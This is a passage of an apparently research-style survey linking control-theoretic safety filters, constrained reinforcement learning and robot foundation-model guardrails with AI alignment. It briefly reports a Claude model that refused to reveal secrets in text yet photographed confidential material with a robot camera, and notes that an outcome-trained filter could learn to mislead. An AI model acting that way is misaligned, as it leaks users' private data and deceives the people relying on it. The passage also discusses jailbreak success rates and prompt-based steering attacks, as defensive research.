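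Other researchers train agents for safety without a constraint. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) reward an agent for carrying out harmless requests, refusing malicious ones and asking the user before it uses a sensitive tool. Asking first resembles deferring in the off-switch game, but the agent learns it as a rule and doesn't need to be uncertain about what the user wants. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a single combined reward from a language-model judge.

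*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) combined the alignment side's *AI Safety Gridworlds* with a constraint of zero danger warnings. Without changing its parameters, the agent writes itself safety rules in English after each round, based on its reward and on warnings that mark dangerous steps without explaining them. In a task where pushing a box into a corner does irreversible damage, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically scored 43 on both the visible reward and the hidden performance measure. When it wrote its rules from reward alone, it scored 45 on the visible reward but only 35 on the hidden measure. A separate safety signal helped even without a constrained optimizer, although someone still had to know which steps were dangerous.

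### How far the two literatures met

Evidence about the leading laboratories is indirect, but it suggests that they combined scores in other ways. Dai and colleagues say that the approach behind Meta's Llama 2 required people to adjust the scores' weights by hand. Girgis and colleagues write that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training with written principles, in practice usually reduces helpfulness and harmlessness to one score. These methods date from 2022 and 2023, and companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so some may use constraints without disclosing it.

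The method has spread among academic researchers well beyond one group. The work described here comes from engineers and computer scientists in China, the United States, Canada and Europe. The Peking group helped by releasing its data and models. Entesari and Fazlyab used BeaverTails, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a general algorithm on the released reward and cost models.

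The method moved between the fields more than the literature did. *Safe RLHF* describes itself as the first integration of safe RL with RLHF, but it cites only two works on constrained RL and doesn't mention Safety Gym. Most of its successors treat alignment narrowly, as avoiding answers that an annotator would label harmful. They rarely examine whether a system would resist correction, or what happens when annotators can't recognize the harm.

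There are exceptions. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the off-switch game, also worked on a constrained form of RLHF, which appeared at the same 2024 conference as *Safe RLHF*. Girgis and colleagues describe the method as setting thresholds for the separate parts of a reward so that training doesn't over-optimize them. The method therefore uses a constraint to guard against misspecification. Girgis and colleagues cite both *Safe RLHF* and inverse reward design.

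Researchers have also brought the method back to robots. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses constrained GRPO to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Members of the Peking group had already worked on SafeVLA, a constrained method for such models. *Physical AI* discusses SafeVLA alongside Safety Gym.

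## Reachability and barrier filters applied to language models

Safe RLHF changes a language model during training and does not check what the model writes afterwards. The braking filter overrides only dangerous commands, without retraining the driver. Control researchers have been trying to build such filters for language models, which requires defining the state, the action and the failure set of a conversation.

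### The metal bowl

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, no harm has occurred yet, and a check for dangerous words would find none. But the child may take a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. The chatbot can prevent this by specifying a microwave-safe bowl at the start, just as the car has to brake well before it reaches the traffic jam.

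The state in their proposal is the chatbot's internal representation of the conversation, and the action is its next utterance. The filter treats the child's behaviour like the wind in a reachability calculation and computes the worst outcome that the designer's assumptions allow. Suppose a safe meal has a margin of +1 and a metal bowl in the microwave has −1. "Take a bowl" has a value of −1, because the child might pick the metal one. "Take a microwave-safe bowl" has a value of +1 if the designer assumes that the child follows explicit instructions. If the designer assumes that the child might do anything, every possible answer has a value of −1, including a refusal. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about people, as the braking guarantee depended on a dry road. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest excluding reckless behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful, and using language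 models to predict what people are likely to do.

The filter has three parts: a fallback policy that only tries to avoid failure, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action, and a rule for replacing actions that don't pass. The system provably never enters the inferred failure set if the monitor's predictions are accurate, the conversation starts in a state the monitor rates as safe, and the person stays within the assumed behaviour. A poor fallback doesn't invalidate this result, but it makes the filter intervene more often.

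This theorem should interest alignment researchers because it holds for any policy behind the filter, including one that pursues an unintended goal. However, it covers only failures the chatbot can infer. If the chatbot wrongly represents the bowl as ceramic, the microwave can catch fire even though the theorem holds.

Someone also has to specify which failures the filter should prevent. Bajcsy and Fisac gave GPT-4 a conversation in which an AI assistant helped a user make popcorn in a covered bowl while the user's parents were out, and asked whether the user might have been harmed. GPT-4 answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the cover. Bajcsy and Fisac present this as anecdotal evidence that a language model could supply common-sense failure sets.

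### Text generation as a dynamical system

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, describe how to treat this as a dynamical system. The exact state is the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far. The cache grows with the text, which makes it impractical for a safety calculation. They therefore use a *hidden state*, the list of numbers that one internal layer computes for the latest token. The filter can add a correction $u_t$ to the hidden state $z_t$ before the model continues:

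$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t + u_t)$$

Here $f$ stands for the language model, which turns one hidden state into the next by writing a token.

A controller cannot instantly move a car ten metres back from a wall, but a program can overwrite a language model's hidden state with any numbers. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that large corrections can push hidden states away from values that occur naturally and so degrade the text. Two corrections of equal size can also have very different effects on next-token probabilities, so their method penalizes a correction by its effect on those probabilities.

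Other researchers treat the layers of the network, rather than positions in the text, as time steps. In *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain that each layer of a residual network adds a change to the numbers it receives, much as a simulation of a moving car adds a small displacement to the car's position at each time step. One pass through the network can then be studied as the path of a moving system.

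Among the early work, Karnik and Bansal cite *Taming AI Bots*, a 2023 paper by Stefano Soatto and colleagues about the controllability of language models. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it to any chosen state. For a chatbot, this would have drawbacks as well as benefits, because the user's prompts are also inputs, and an attacker could use them to steer the chatbot towards the states that a filter is meant to avoid.

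### Six designs

CBF-LLM (Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue, 2024) uses control barrier functions to constrain the probabilities of the next token. SaP (Xin Chen, Yarden As and Andreas Krause, 2025) approximates the set of safe hidden states with a polytope, a region with flat sides, and moves an unsafe hidden state to a nearby point inside it.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, replaced the flat sides with curved boundaries. Their method, BarrierSteer, learns these boundaries by training neural networks on responses labelled safe or unsafe. The label applies to the whole response, so every token of a harmful answer becomes an unsafe example, even a harmless first word. When a hidden state falls outside the learned region, BarrierSteer calculates the smallest change that satisfies the barrier rule. It uses a formula where SaP has to search, and Tran and colleagues report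 that this makes steering 58 to 79 times faster. In tests with ten kinds of attack on four families of models, it substantially reduced the attacks' success rates.

Designers can also train separate barriers, for example for violence and for privacy, and merge their values $b_k$ into one:

$$B = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_k e^{-\kappa b_k}$$

The merged barrier is conservative. With $\kappa = 4$ and barrier values of 2 and 0.5, $B$ is 0.499, just below the smaller value. If both values are 0.1, $B$ is −0.07, so the state counts as unsafe under the merged barrier although it is safe under each separate barrier.

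BarrierSteer uses only the latest change in the hidden state and doesn't predict where the text is heading. Karnik and Bansal's BRT-Align does predict this. Its name refers to the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states that lead to failure. Pandya and colleagues' ReGuard filters an agent's actions based on their consequences. The barrier-Lyapunov filter in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the most mathematical of the six. It keeps a toxicity score a fixed distance below its limit.

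| Filter | What it monitors | What defines failure | How it intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-LLM | Text generation, token by token | A control barrier function | Constrains next-token probabilities |
| SaP | Hidden states | Flat boundaries learned from data | Searches for a nearby safe hidden state |
| BRT-Align | Hidden states, with a forecast of the rest of the text | An offensive-language classifier | Tries random corrections and keeps the best |
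| ReGuard | A text description of the agent's surroundings | Measured outcomes, such as a collision | Substitutes a recovery action |
| BarrierSteer | Hidden states | Curved boundaries learned from labelled responses | Calculates the smallest correction |
| Barrier-Lyapunov filter | The last token's representation, layer by layer | A smooth toxicity score with a margin | Adjusts the first token's representation |

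### BRT-Align: steering away from offensive text

Karnik and Bansal defined failure with an existing classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, that estimates the probability that a text is offensive. The margin is 0.5 minus this probability, so a text fails when the probability exceeds 0.5. They collected responses from five open models to prompts from BeaverTails, the dataset behind Safe RLHF, and trained a value function to predict the lowest margin the rest of the text will reach.

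Suppose the probabilities of offence after four successive tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The margins are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3. A check of the current text detects no problem until the fourth token, but the correct value is already −0.3 at the first token. If the value is at or below a chosen threshold, BRT-Align samples small random corrections to the hidden state and applies the one with the highest predicted value. Otherwise it leaves the text alone.

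Unlike the car's value function, BRT-Align's value function predicts what happens if nobody intervenes. A negative value is therefore a reason to steer the language model, and failure may still be avoidable.

Karnik and Bansal also assume *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes the most probable token, so each text has exactly one continuation. Chatbots often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, which gives a text many possible continuations. Planning for the worst one would not work, because a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so an offensive continuation is always possible. A filter for random sampling would have to limit the probability of failure instead.

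One version of the monitor learns from the margins along the whole text, using the discounted reachability equation, and the other learns only from the verdict on the finished text. The table shows how well each monitor classified responses from Llama2-7b. RE-Control is an earlier method that also learns a value function.

| Monitor | Unsafe responses recognized | Safe responses recognized |
|---|---|---|
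| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align, whole text | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| BRT-Align, final verdict | 96.0% | 84.0% |

SaP flagged nearly everything and RE-Control flagged nothing, which may reflect their settings in this test more than the ideas behind them. BRT-Align clearly did better, but it still raised many false alarms. The classifier rated about 14 percent of Llama2-7b's responses to BeaverTails prompts as unsafe. At that rate, the whole-text version would flag about 354 of 1,000 responses, and about 215 of those flags would be wrong. These false alarms matter little if a flag only leads to a gentle correction, but they would be a nuisance if the system stopped writing at every flag.

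The whole-text version raised its first correct alarm earlier, on average between the 7th and 12th token depending on the model, compared with the 10th to 29th for the other version. Karnik and Bansal report that the whole-text version gives 7 to 10 tokens of warning. In one example, the monitor raised the alarm before a man who approaches a footballer in a restaurant insults him.

The steering tests used only prompts that had led to unsafe responses. With the whole-text version, the share of responses that became safe ranged from 54 percent for Falcon-7B to 85 percent for Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 12 to 40 percent for SaP. BRT-Align's responses were less closely related to the prompt by a standard measure of similarity, and some examples are odd. In one, a model had continued a question about the reader's feelings with a description of sexual violence against a child. The steered version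 asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm". In another, steering changed a model's denial of the Holocaust into a garbled statement that the Holocaust was real.

A more basic problem with these steering results is that the same classifier defined the failure set, supplied the training data and graded the responses. The results show that BRT-Align can produce responses that the classifier rates as safe, but not that people would find those responses safe. The classifier may miss dangerous responses that contain no offensive language, such as a politely written recipe for methamphetamine. The UltraSafety test set consists of jailbreak prompts written as harmful instructions, yet the classifier rated 96 percent of Llama2-7b's unsteered responses to them as safe. Some of these responses may have been harmless nonsense, but others may have been polite and dangerous.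 Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that harms such as misinformation and encouragement of self-harm would need other classifiers.

### ReGuard: learning from consequences

Pandya and colleagues avoided the classifier by defining failure by what happens in the world. In their main test, a language-model agent drives a simulated car past obstacles. At each step, the agent reads a description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses a steering command from a short list. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. They trained ReGuard, a small language model with one billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in the simulator. It learned to predict whether the car could still avoid failure and to choose the recovery action.

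Each filter first drove by itself. Some rows don't add up to 100 percent because some runs ended in neither a failure nor an arrival.

| Filter | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
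| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The policy in the third row learned from a language model that judged whether each action would keep the car safe. When Pandya and colleagues replaced this judge with the filter with full access to the state, the same training method reached 81.9 percent. So the training method worked, but the language model's reward measured safety poorly, which an alignment researcher would call misspecification. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training for the task, and both are now old models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

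ReGuard's monitor recognized 99 percent of the actions after which its recovery policy kept the car safe, but it had one serious weakness. It also approved 44 percent of the actions after which recovery failed. The braking filter made the same mistake on the wet road, where it overestimated the brakes. An engineer could find and correct that error because it was a wrong number in a formula, but ReGuard's error is harder to find and correct because it is somewhere in a neural network.

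Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three other language models of increasing size, intervening only when its monitor predicted a failure. ReGuard improved all three without retraining them. For comparison, they trained a version of LlamaGuard, a standard filter that blocks unsafe output but offers no alternative. LlamaGuard had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it blocked an action. The cars reached the goal no more often than without a filter. Adding the recovery policy that had scored 81.9 percent alone didn't help substantially, because LlamaGuard had learned to recognize only actions that cause a collision at the next step, when it was too late for the recovery policy to act.

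In a third experiment, the language model could only advise a driver, played by another language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct action, so its task was to get the driver to take it. The driver succeeded in 45 percent of runs alone and 64 percent with ReGuard's advice. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, ReGuard emphasized the danger and put the safe action in capital letters. This is reasonable when a car is about to hit something. But a system that learns only from outcomes will use whatever wording works, and the failure set, which contained only collisions and leaving the road, would not have discouraged it from lying.

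The shopping test, which had only eight starting carts, is much weaker evidence. An agent had to bring the total of an online cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight carts (87.5 percent), and the small model from which ReGuard was trained succeeded with five.

Learning from outcomes also requires a simulator that computes them correctly. Such a simulator is easy to build for a shopping budget and possible to build for a car, but Pandya and colleagues call building one an open challenge for many other tasks. Their filter must be retrained if the definition of failure changes.

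### What the guarantees cover

For the car, the mathematical failure set and the harm were practically the same, since everyone agrees on what hitting a wall means. With a language-model filter, they are several steps apart. A text may harm someone, a classifier scores the text, a second network estimates that score from hidden states, and the filter keeps the estimate within a limit. Proving that the estimate stays within the limit does not show that it matches the classifier's score, or that the score reflects the harm.

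The barrier-Lyapunov filter has the most detailed proof. An earlier filter by João Pedro Silvestre and colleagues kept a toxicity score below a limit but allowed it to come arbitrarily close. Singh and colleagues add a minimum clearance. Let $h$ be the distance below the limit and $\varepsilon$ the clearance. They use a penalty such as

$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}$$

which grows without bound as $h$ approaches $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.41 at $h = 0.3$ and 2.4 at $h = 0.11$. The filter has to reduce the penalty whenever $h$ is below a target, which was 0.3 in their simulation. They prove that $h$ then never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is smaller.

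The theorem applies to an idealized network in which the numbers change continuously through the network, whereas real networks have separate layers. The proof also assumes a smooth toxicity score, allows corrections of any size, and covers only states in which a correction can affect the score. Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated network with two tokens, each a point on a circle. No run exceeded the toxicity limit, but 2 of 150 broke the guaranteed clearance, even without any disturbance, probably because the computer updated the correction at intervals while the proof assumes continuous updates. The filter stayed much further from the limit than the earlier one, with a median closest distance of 0.34 instead of 0.08, but its corrections were about 56 times as large. In a real model, corrections that large might well ruin the text. Singh and colleagues make no claims about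 deployed language models.

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) applies a barrier filter to models that generate images, trajectories or robot movements by refining random noise step by step. The noise almost never satisfies the constraint, so the filter starts with a region wide enough to contain it and gradually narrows this region to the safe set. Early corrections disturb the result least because its details are not yet fixed. Randomness does not prevent the filter from working, since the program has access to each random number before it computes the correction.

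The method worked very well for constraints that a formula can express. In one experiment, a robot arm had to push a block without jerky movements. The original policy broke the limit on jerkiness an average of 14 times per episode. With the filter, it never broke the limit in 100 episodes and did the task equally well. The constraint applied directly to the planned movements, so the calculation needed no classifier.

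Gadginmath and colleagues also used neural-network classifiers as barriers to keep inappropriate content out of images. This failed several times because the classifier rated unsafe images as safe with high confidence, so the barrier condition was already satisfied and the filter did nothing. They conclude that their theorem guarantees that an output lies in the set the barrier defines, whether or not that set matches what people mean by safety.

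Another problem arose with image models that work on a compressed representation and decode it at the end, where the filter could steer the representation but the decoded image did not satisfy the constraint exactly. Filters on the hidden states of language models face a similar difficulty, because the harm comes from the text or from what people do with it. Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer's guarantees hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property.

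ReGuard's failure set is closest to the harm itself, but its learned monitor has no proof of correctness and a high measured error rate. The barrier-Lyapunov filter has a proof, but the proof relies on a far less realistic model. Neither failure set includes deceiving a user or resisting correction, the behaviours that worry many alignment researchers most. The theorem in *Human-AI Safety* would in principle allow such a failure set, but the system would then need to detect deception from its own internal state. Nobody has a margin function that measures how close a system is to deception in the way that distance from a wall measures how close a robot is to a collision.

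## Robots driven by foundation models as shared ground since 2023

A robot that takes orders in ordinary language can fail in ways that concern both AI alignment and robot safety researchers. Its arm can hit someone, which engineers can prevent by measuring distances. It can also misunderstand an order or accept a harmful one, which engineers can't prevent in the same way because sensors can't measure what the speaker meant.

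Robots driven by foundation models have become much more capable since late 2023, largely because of vision-language-action models (VLAs). *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 post by researchers who are founding an institute for the subject, describes a popular way to build a VLA. Developers start with a model trained on images and text and reassign its least-used tokens to stand for movements. They then train it on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. The model keeps some of its general knowledge, perhaps including the fact that towels burn, but researchers don't understand well how this knowledge combines with the new movement tokens.

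A chatbot's safety training may not carry over to a robot. In a 2025 test, a Claude model refused to reveal a user's secrets in text, but it photographed confidential material with a robot's camera and handed it over. People can also trick robots driven by foundation models into harmful actions. Safety training is harder to do on robots than on chatbots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, points out that feedback on physical runs is expensive to collect and that a robot that explores unsafely during training can do physical damage.

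*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, divides robot safety into three parts. Action safety requires movements to be physically feasible and within constraints. Decision safety requires an action to make sense in its context, and human-centered safety requires the robot to respect people's intentions and norms. Control theorists have long worked on action safety, and alignment researchers have long worked on intentions. Neither group had paid much attention to decision safety, such as whether a robot should put a pan down on a towel.

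### "Put the pan on the stove"

Suppose a household robot receives this order while a tea towel lies on a hot burner. Developers usually stack several protections, and the order passes through them roughly like this:

1. The language model decides whether to accept the order. Nothing about it is harmful, so the model accepts.
2. The model compares the order with written safety rules and with what the camera shows. A rule about keeping cloth away from heat applies, provided that the model notices the towel and knows that the burner is on.
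3. A planning model breaks the order into steps. It can put "move the towel" first, or ask the person whether the burner should be on at all.
4. The VLA turns each step into movements. Its training may have made it less likely to knock over a glass on the way.
5. A collision filter checks each movement against the distance to people and obstacles, and replaces it if necessary.
6. An emergency stop lets a person halt the robot.

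If the model fails to detect the towel at the second step, the collision filter probably won't stop the pan from setting it on fire, because the pan comes down slowly, touches nobody and stays within every force limit.

The collision filter is still necessary because the language model may be too slow to protect someone who walks up to the stove. If the model takes two seconds to respond, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. With a filter that runs 15 times a second, like the one that protected the bag of Skittles, the person moves only 11 cm between checks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar layered system at Google, which includes both reasoning about what an action means and collision avoidance.

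### Google's written rules and the ASIMOV benchmarks

In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws are in English. Language models removed that obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) tested "constitutions", which are safety rules in ordinary language given to the model before the user's order. People wrote some of them, and a language model generated others. The researchers also amended the rules automatically, which raised one generated constitution's "alignment rate" on their new ASIMOV benchmark from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

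Google's first *Gemini Robotics* (2025) report defines alignment on ASIMOV as the share of cases in which the model's label, safe or unsafe, matches people's judgment. By this measure, the model still got almost one case in five wrong with the amended constitution. The measure is narrower than what researchers usually mean by "alignment", since a model can correctly label an action unsafe and still carry it out. The report also uses ASIMOV questions based on real injury reports. Google had trained its robot reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, on questions of this type, but the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well, so most of the ability to answer them probably came from general training.

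Google has extended the benchmark three times. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (*ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, 2025) used generated images and videos of scenes turning from safe to unsafe to test whether models detect the danger and intervene. They also trained models to reason about the limits of a specific robot body, which might include the heaviest pan its gripper can hold.

The next version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came with Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) in July. It tests the planning model that sends instructions to the VLA. Google DeepMind lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, not sending the VLA tasks it probably can't do, and asking a person when the order or scene is unclear.

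The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, dates from 10 November 2026 and contains hundreds of prompts that test whether a robot's model can be tricked. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 82 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. News reports disagree on what the figure measures. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, treats it as a score on the new benchmark, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says that Google did not identify it as one. By Google's figures, successful attempts fell from 18 in 100 to 1 in 200, but someone who made 200 independent attempts at the lower rate would still have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The 99.5 percent figure is also for Argon, not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA that Google released the same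 day.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice should cover. If two checks each miss 5 percent of dangers independently, only 0.25 percent of dangers get past both. But checks that rely on the same model and camera may miss the same dangers, in which case the second check adds little.

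According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, for example, the model can halt a humanoid when someone is near and restart it once the area is clear. But Google also says that the model's person detection is not a guaranteed, safety-rated system. If someone approaches a robot once an hour and the model misses 0.5 percent of approaches, it will miss 5,000 in a million hours. The factory standard's default for an automatic protective stop allows less than one dangerous failure in that time. The model can add a useful layer of protection, but it can't replace the certified sensor.

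### SafeVLA: constraints in training

Google's rules mostly affect the model that reasons and plans, whereas SafeVLA, from the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF, trains the model that moves the robot. It uses constrained RL in simulated homes, where a robot has to find and fetch objects without hitting furniture or disturbing other things. The researchers reported that this reduced the cumulative safety cost by about 84 percent compared with the best earlier method and slightly increased the number of tasks the robot completed.

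As in Safety Gym, a limit on expected cost permits some bad runs. *VLSA* (2025) also argues that a robot trained this way has no explicit mechanism to enforce limits during use, so its behaviour depends on the model's probabilistic output. *VLSA* instead adds a constraint layer that corrects the robot's movements without retraining the model. The layer protects against errors that remain after training, but only those that would violate a constraint it contains.

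*ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps the training but replaces the multiplier with reachability, using a safe set learned from camera images. Training focuses on the task inside that set and on recovery near its edge. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by an average of 57 percent compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

In *ShieldVLA*, a vision-language model produces the safety labels by scoring scenes against a written rubric. This saves people from labelling every step, but the result depends on the model's judgment. Pandya and colleagues' driving policy did badly for this reason when it learned from a language model's judgments. A newer scoring model may well do better, but better safety scores from that same model wouldn't prove it.

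*SafeDojo* addresses a different weakness, the need for a robot to cause accidents in order to learn from them. Its world model predicts the video that would follow an action, then estimates progress from the predicted images and collision risk from its internal representation of the scene. The robot can therefore learn from predicted accidents in place of many real ones.

### Filters that read the scene

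*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adds a safety layer to the end of an existing robot model and finds that the layer keeps movements safe with little loss of performance. But an expert has to supply the constraints, and writing them all by hand is hard even for one task. The paper suggests that language models could eventually write such layers. A robot could also work out its constraints from what it sees.

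RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), automates part of this. It works in two stages. First, a separate language model combines general safety rules with a description of the robot's surroundings and derives specific constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. For the stove, one constraint could be

$$\neg\,\text{pan on stove} \;\;\mathcal{U}\;\; \text{towel removed}$$

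which means that the pan must stay off the stove until the towel is gone. A planning algorithm then looks for a plan that satisfies the constraints and departs as little as possible from what the user asked. If the original plan was to put the pan down at once, the new one moves the towel first. In tests with jailbreak attacks, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 percent to less than 2.5 percent.

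The planning stage can be exact, but the first stage depends on a language model's judgment. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran et al., 2026) also derives constraints from the scene and enforces them, with probabilistic guarantees. Some such uncertainty is hard to avoid. If a model picks the right constraints 95 percent of the time and the controller then keeps to them 99 percent of the time, the best general bound on failure is 6 percent, however good the controller's mathematics is.

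Constraints from a scene can also control movement directly. Suppose the robot must keep a hot pan at least 0.3 m from the towel. With $d$ as the distance between them, the barrier function is

$$h = d - 0.3$$

At a distance of 0.5 m, $h$ is 0.2, and the simplest barrier rule lets the pan approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. The pan never reaches the towel, but it also can't reach the stove until the robot moves the towel. The filter can't plan that step, so the robot still needs the planner. If the vision model misclassifies the towel as a ceramic mat, the towel gets no barrier.

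### The argument of Robey and colleagues

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argued in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, April 2026) that aligning the model is not enough. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarizes their reasoning. Alignment taught chatbots to refuse requests that are dangerous in almost any setting, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, but the danger of many robot actions depends on the setting. Pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but the same movement over someone's hand can cause a burn that nobody can undo. Shutting down at predefined limits worked for older robots because engineers could foresee most of the risks, but they can't do that for a robot that adapts to new surroundings.

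Robey and colleagues therefore want protections that take account of context. They recommend explicit rules in the model's instructions, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that shows when an action is safe.

The argument that robots need context is convincing, but its contrast with chatbots is too sharp, because a chatbot also has to distinguish a novelist who asks about picking a lock from a burglar. "Alignment" in this argument mostly means training a model to refuse. In the broader sense of pursuing what people intend, a robot that avoids pouring water on a hand is better aligned, so the argument supports more alignment research as well as more engineering.

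A harder problem is that judging the context again requires an AI model, which may be wrong. Fazl Barez, a co-author, wants safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right". In *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), he proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake. Such a zone would prevent most scalds, but it would also stop the robot from helping a patient put on a coat. A designer could let the model add restrictions to a fixed set but never remove any, so the robot would follow the fixed rules even when the model was wrong. For tasks that require touching people, though, something has to decide when contact is acceptable.

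### Standards for a robot without a fixed job

*The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, a newsletter article, notes that the revised ISO 10218 appeared in February 2025 and Google's first Gemini Robotics models in March. Engineers assess each application separately under the standard, but a robot that accepts any spoken order could get a new application with each one. Most homes also fall outside the standard.

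Legged robots are also harder to stop safely. A robot arm on a fixed base can usually stop and hold its position, but a humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped to avoid hitting. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. The standard concerns stability, so it would not address whether a household robot understood an order correctly.

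### Whether the communities have joined

The byline of *Beyond alignment* is good evidence of contact between the fields. George Pappas and Vijay Kumar are established researchers in control and robotics at the University of Pennsylvania. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon works on attacks against machine learning models, and Barez leads research on AI safety and interpretability at Oxford. The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation helped fund the work, as did Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of alignment research.

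At Google, much of the safety work happens within the robotics team. ASIMOV-2.0 has seven authors, five of whom are also on the team list for Gemini Robotics 2. This overlap makes it easier to apply safety findings to the robots, but it also means Google largely designs its own safety tests.

Each field's papers have also begun to appear at the other's conferences. The references in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* include interpretability research on VLAs at the robot learning conference CoRL, Robey's work on jailbreaking robots at the robotics conference ICRA, and Pandya and colleagues' control-theoretic filter at a conference on safe and ethical AI. The post thanks both Adam Gleave, who runs the alignment organization FAR.AI, and the control theorist Claire Tomlin. Its organizers also planned a workshop at CoRL in 2026. Still, the post describes robotics conferences as almost exclusively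 about capabilities, with safety usually meaning collision avoidance and limits on force. The organizers are raising money to change this, so they have an interest in stressing the gap, but they also know both fields well.

The technical papers suggest that methods have moved between the two fields more than research questions have. *SafeDojo* classes SafeVLA as "policy-level alignment", although the harms in SafeVLA's training are mostly collisions and disturbed objects. None of the four abilities in ASIMOV-Agentic concerns whether a robot would resist correction or pursue a goal that nobody gave it. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety*, a forum post, applies alignment and other standard AI safety topics to robots, but it finds unsolved problems under every heading and reports no experiments.

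Ideas have also moved from robots to chatbots. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that autonomous robots rarely depend on a learned policy behaving correctly in all circumstances, and recommends the same caution for language models. Many chatbot systems already combine classifiers, planners and programs that carry out actions, but developers have no general theory of how guarantees for the parts combine into a guarantee for the whole system.

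## Guaranteed Safe AI: whether guarantees can extend to general agents

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that advanced AI should come with the kind of safety evidence that regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear plants. The group includes alignment researchers such as Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, as well as Sanjit Seshia, Clark Barrett and Alessandro Abate, who work on *formal verification*, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. They argue that testing, the current practice, can find failures but can't rule them out. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

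### A world model, a specification and a verifier

This kind of guarantee needs three components. The *world model* predicts how the AI's output would affect the outside world. The *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the output against both and produces a certificate that other people can check, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The braking filter is a small example. Its world model is the stopping-distance formula, and its specification is "do not touch the wall." On the wet road, the world model was wrong even though the proof was still correct.

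A safety specification also differs from an ordinary reward in that it must be possible to satisfy completely, so a system that has met the specification gains nothing by optimizing further.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
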